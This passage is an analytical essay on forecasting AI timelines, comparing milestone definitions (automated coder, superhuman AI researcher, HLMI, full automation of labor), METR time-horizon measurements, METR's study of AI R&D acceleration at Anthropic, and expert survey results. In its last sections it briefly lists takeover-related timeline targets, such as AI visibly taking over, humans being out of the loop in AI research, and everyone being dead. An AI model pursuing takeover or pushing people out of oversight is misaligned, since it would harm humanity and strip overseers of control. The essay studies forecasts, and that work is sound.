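Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model shows how this might happen. In the model, developers train AI with more *effective compute* each year, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms. This lets AI do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including some in chip and algorithm design. AI's work adds to that of human researchers, so chips and algorithms improve faster, effective compute grows faster, and AI can take over still more tasks. Tasks that only people can do slow this process, so the speed-up is modest at first and becomes dramatic only when few such tasks remain.

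Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take about 10,000 times more effective compute. He gave about a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, and about a 25% chance that it would last less than one.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, divides the same process into named milestones:

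- *Automated coder* (AC): the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI researcher* (SAR): roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI): AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company could reach AC while its engineers were still useful, as long as it would lose more by giving up the AI than by giving up the engineers. This makes AC easier to reach than "full automation of coding" might suggest. The test is hard to apply because no company will ever face that choice, so somebody has to infer from other evidence which it would keep. TED-AI doesn't use this test. It is close to a demanding version of AGI, and both definitions leave it unclear what "virtually all" means.

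### How METR measures a time horizon

Until 2026 the AI Futures Project inferred the date of AC mainly from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is

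chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. If *b* were 1, the agent would reach 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR's tasks have checkable answers and the people METR times are new to them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

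By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

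For the update, METR also tested the models on work that requires judgement, and they did worse. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review's coverage. This matters for SAR because a researcher must decide which experiments are worth running.

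The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distorts the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part, since the best models passed that range long ago.

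A harsher criticism is that METR horizons overstate how much real work AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, a forecaster who assumes that a week-long horizon means AI can do a week of unsupervised research will predict that ability much too early.

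### Coding speed-up and revenue as substitutes

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives two reasons for looking beyond time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will speed up as effective compute grows, and different assumptions about this can change the forecast date enormously.

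The first problem can shift a forecast by years. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. It would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in mid-2027, a working year in mid-2028 and a working century in mid-2030. The first and last dates are three years apart, even though they come from the same trend. Any acceleration would bring all three forward.

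Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift* instead, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

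The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which is probably an overestimate. The simple forecast moves to spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and to autumn 2027 if it starts from 4. That gap of two and a half years is large, but the uplift AC requires is much less uncertain than the horizon it requires.

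Their other substitute is revenue. Companies have to account for it, which makes it harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but it also depends on prices and competition. Lifland and colleagues found that horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for AC, which they took as mildly encouraging. Each author then weighed the methods and produced an overall forecast for AC, on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

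| August 2026 forecast of AC | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's study of Anthropic

Less than three months later, these forecasts were out of date. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and published the results on 5 November. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress itself, not task length or coding speed.

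Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. The measurement covers well-specified tasks, so, like the time horizon, it does not capture judgement.

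If the earlier rate is 1, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress implies a much larger one in researchers' work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a round figure of two for the overall speed-up. She now works at METR but had no part in the study. Capability depends on both training compute and software, but AI speeds up only the software, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings her very uncertain estimate to about ten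 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration below half, which by the calculation above would leave a speed-up of less than 1.45. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli means compute for experiments. Part of the dispute is over whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra compute, since on his account the company buys it because AI has made it more useful.

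The AI Futures Project treated the study as its most important new evidence. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

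They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives SAR by the end of 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of labour uplift gives mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

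### The case against the forecasts

Google DeepMind's data suggest otherwise. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

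The October index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, though Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results in mind. DeepMind's experience shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster, which is a reason to treat AC and SAR as separate milestones. It does not refute a forecast of SAR, because SAR needs to happen at only one company.

Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public can inspect the benchmark trend, but not the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was allowed to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it did.

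Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether even an exact milestone has been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its public offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

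In 2025, Barnett and Erdil questioned the emphasis on research. They argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. By their reading of official US statistics, private research and development had added only about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since the late 1980s. They also thought fully automating research would require such a wide range of abilities that AI would already be doing much of the economy's other work by then.

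Barnett and Erdil's point about economic value is a good reason not to use AI research as a proxy for growth. But forecasters who watch AI research mostly care about how soon more powerful AI will arrive, and a few thousand researchers can change that date without noticeably raising national output. The evidence on the order of events is mixed so far. Anthropic's progress has sped up while AI is far from automating most ordinary work, which is not what one would expect from Barnett and Erdil's argument. However, the models' poor results on judgement support their view that research requires much more than coding.

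### An AI population that needs no people

Cotra's target from January 2026, a self-sufficient AI population, is narrow in a different way. Its only condition is that the AI systems need no human labour, but that condition covers a whole industrial system, including the mines and chip factories.

A company could have SAR in a data centre without the public knowing, whereas self-sufficiency requires machines working in the physical world. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she calls self-sufficiency relatively concrete and easy to imagine. It also bears directly on the fear that AI might wipe out humanity, since AI systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would not last long.

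Lee disputes Cotra's forecast that self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of about fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still are not. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. He also says that chip factories depend on knowledge their workers have never written down. Cotra replies that training AI on such knowledge would be very profitable, and that humanoid robots are held back mostly by their "brains", which are improving quickly.

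Cotra concedes that this is a late milestone and that weaker versions would probably be more useful to policymakers. For example, one could forecast how many people a given AI population still needs. She finds it plausible that a few thousand people could support millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

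## How much of the disagreement over dates comes from the choice of target?

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at everything. It worded the question in two ways, and the median dates came out 69 years apart. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results in October 2025. Their 2,778 respondents had all published recently at one of six leading AI venues, and a different random group answered each version:

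- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 1,714 people who answered gave it a 50% chance by 2047.
- *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The 774 people who answered gave it a 50% chance by 2116.

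Grace and colleagues told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore roles such as jury member, where being human is an advantage in itself. Two earlier rounds of the survey had produced similar gaps:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

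By these definitions, there should be almost no gap. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the difference but suggest some possibilities. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That could explain a 69-year gap only if the FAOL group expected a catastrophe that set AI back by generations, which seems unlikely.

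The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well specified, while "occupation" suggests responsibility, judgement and manual work.

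If so, the 69-year gap measures how sensitive the answers are to wording, and is weak evidence of how long the world would have to wait between the two events. Another result supports this reading. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and far from the 93-year wait for FAOL.

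The 2116 date also depends on a fitted curve. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The second half were therefore not normally asked about any year after 2073. The format made a large difference even when the target was the same. The forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years among respondents who gave years and 34 years among those who gave probabilities. The choice of target mattered much less for the 10% dates, which were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

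These forecasts are now three years old. The same survey gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. By March 2026, one researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had seen AI agents complete what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on large software projects, according to its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. AI Impacts has since begun a fourth round of its survey.

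### Two meanings of HLMI

Before AI Impacts used the term HLMI, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used it for a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom polled 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. The 170 who responded gave a median date of 2040.

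AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a date of 2061, two decades later than the date from Müller and Bostrom's survey about three years earlier. The later survey used a harder target and asked different people, so the gap may not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. The two results aren't enough to work out how much each difference contributed. Müller and Bostrom's definition was also loose. They wrote afterwards that it might have been better to specify whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

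People still confuse the two meanings. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text for RAND, report the AI Impacts dates correctly but partly misdescribe the targets. In one passage they use Müller and Bostrom's wording for AI Impacts' HLMI result. They also write that FAOL requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to disregard adoption. This wrongly makes the 69 years look like the time businesses would need to start using the technology. They put the effect of framing within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, but the survey found 17 for HLMI.

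### What the same people say about different targets

The AI Impacts survey compares answers from two different groups of people. Asking the same people about several targets is more informative, and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports their answers on AI.

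The median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave 85%. The median forecasts that the world economy would pass the tournament's 15% growth threshold by 2100 were 2.75% for superforecasters and 19% for experts. If one takes these medians at face value and assumes that only AGI could cause such growth, superforecasters thought that AGI, if it arrived by 2100, had less than a 4% chance of causing it by then, and experts about 22%. If the organisers had asked only about AGI, they would have reported that the two groups nearly agreed.

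A follow-up survey of the participants shows how unreliable such answers can be. In that survey AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070, although in the tournament they had given Bostrom's affirmation 21% by 2050. The stricter target could reasonably explain that difference, but other answers were inconsistent. Participants gave a probability for "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year of 15% growth, and a separate one for a year of 15% growth by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high, because the event is the same and the deadline is 30 years later. Yet the median expert gave 16% for the first and 10% for the second, and among specialists in AI the figures were 15% and 5%. The label "transformative AI" seems to have raised the answers by itself.

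The institute's newer project, the LEAP panel, also has more than one target. Sarma and colleagues report that in its first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from 2026, gives the panel's median date for AGI as 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which panelists thought about 80% likely. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. The panel therefore expects very large effects from AI well before AGI as LEAP defines it, whereas the tournament's superforecasters expected AGI without explosive growth. Whether large effects or AGI comes first depends on how much impact the forecaster means.

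The Redwood post gives dates for several more closely related targets, some alongside Cotra's dates. The researcher uses Cotra's notion of *parity*: AI reaches parity in a field when firing all the humans working there would be better than going back to 2020-era AI. For AI research, the Redwood median was early 2031 and Cotra's was early 2030. For everything needed to maintain and improve AI, including mining and manufacturing, the medians were late 2034 and mid-2032, though the Redwood version also covers everything needed to win a war. So changing the target moved each person's date by about two and a half to four years, and changing the person moved it by one to two and a half, both far less than 69 years.

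Even these differences overstate the expected wait between milestones, as subtracting one published median from another is liable to do. Suppose automating AI research has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking twenty, and the next milestone then has a 60% chance of taking one more year and a 40% chance of taking ten, independently of the first. The median wait between the two milestones is one year. But both steps go quickly only 36% of the time, so the median date for the second milestone is 12 years away, ten years after the median for the first. The Redwood researcher's medians for research parity and for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) were about three and a half years apart, but the expected wait between them, if parity came before 2035, was about 1.75 years.

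Some targets are not capabilities at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines:

- the time until an AI system with particular capabilities exists
- the time until AI has some impact on the physical world
- the time until the point of no return
- the time until AI has taken over AI research and people are functionally out of the loop
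- the time until AI has visibly taken over
- the time until everyone is dead.

Mowshowitz gives very different odds for items on this list. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 is not far below 50%, but calls it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. He uses "superintelligence" for both SAR and TED-AI, so a reader who sees only that word could mistake a forecast about automated research for one about all digital work.

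### What different people say about the same target

The main forecasts differ in who made them, what they were about and when they were made:

| Forecaster | Target | Made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | HLMI: most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Tournament experts | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | October 2022 | 2046 |
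| Tournament superforecasters | The same four tests | October 2022 | 2060 |
| Tournament superforecasters | A year of 15% world growth | October 2022 | 2.75% by 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | FAOL | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Ege Erdil | All remote work | 2025 | About 2045 |
| Redwood Research | AI research parity | March 2026 | Early 2031 |
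| LEAP experts | AGI: beats the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | SAR | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | General AI: four tests, including building a model car | December 2026 | April 2030 |

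The tournament separates differences in belief from differences in target fairly well, because experts and superforecasters answered the same question by the same deadline, after four months in which they could try to persuade one another. Their medians for the four tests were still 14 years apart. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for its stricter AGI question was 2040. The two sets of tests are similar, but the tournament used the video game Montezuma's Revenge instead of the model car, which surely made its set easier. Superforecasters still put their version 20 years later than the Metaculus median. The difference in targets cannot explain that gap, because AI should pass the easier set sooner.

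The SAR forecasts of November 2026 are much closer together. Lifland and colleagues called SAR in 2027 likely, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Mowshowitz put the probability somewhat under 50%. He added that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR had appeared by the end of 2028. Both had read METR's study of Anthropic and used the AI Futures Project's definition, so the remaining disagreement is a modest one about how likely SAR is in 2027.

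Redwood's forecast looks much later than Mowshowitz's. In spring 2026 its researcher put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Part of the difference from Mowshowitz could come from the target. By "full automation" the researcher meant that firing all the humans would slow research by only about 5%, which is a different test from SAR. But the researcher also gave a 30% probability for parity, a weaker condition, by the same date, compared with perhaps 26% for full automation. A change of definition on that scale therefore moves the probability by only a few percentage points.

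The date of the forecast probably matters more. In less than three months, Kokotajlo went from even odds of SAR before 2029 to thinking it likely in 2027. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, changed his view in the same direction more slowly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he recalls saying in January that fully automated AI research would be shocking in 2027, imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. When he recorded the episode on 3 July, he found it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. Between June and December, the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier by nearly three years. A disagreement between a March forecast and a November one might therefore disappear if both people answered today.

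Most old forecasts were also too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' late dates from 2022. It is weaker evidence against their scepticism about growth, because someone can badly underestimate what AI will do in a laboratory and still be right about the world economy.

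Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement over dates, and the comparisons above support this. Sarma and colleagues don't estimate the share that definitions explain, and the published forecasts don't allow anyone else to do so with much confidence. To separate the effect of definitions from other disagreement, the same people would have to give full probability distributions for several targets at the same time. Even then, the share would depend on which targets the organiser chose. It would be small for targets as close as research parity and full automation, but very large for AGI and 15% growth.

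People also disagree about how far apart the targets are. Wiblin lists four open questions that divide those who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. Three affect when research will be automated: how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, whether current training methods leave out some crucial ability, and how far training on checkable tasks such as coding carries over to messy ones. The fourth is how much progress would speed up afterwards. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI might find that progress only doubled, if a shortage of computing power held back experiments, or that it sped up 10- or 20-fold.

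The choice of target matters a great deal to someone who expects a twofold speed-up, because they will put automated research and a transformed economy many years apart, much further apart than someone who expects a 20-fold speed-up would. Lifland and colleagues are near the 20-fold end, since they think TED-AI may well arrive in the same year as SAR.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, so they could agree on every score for next year and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive.
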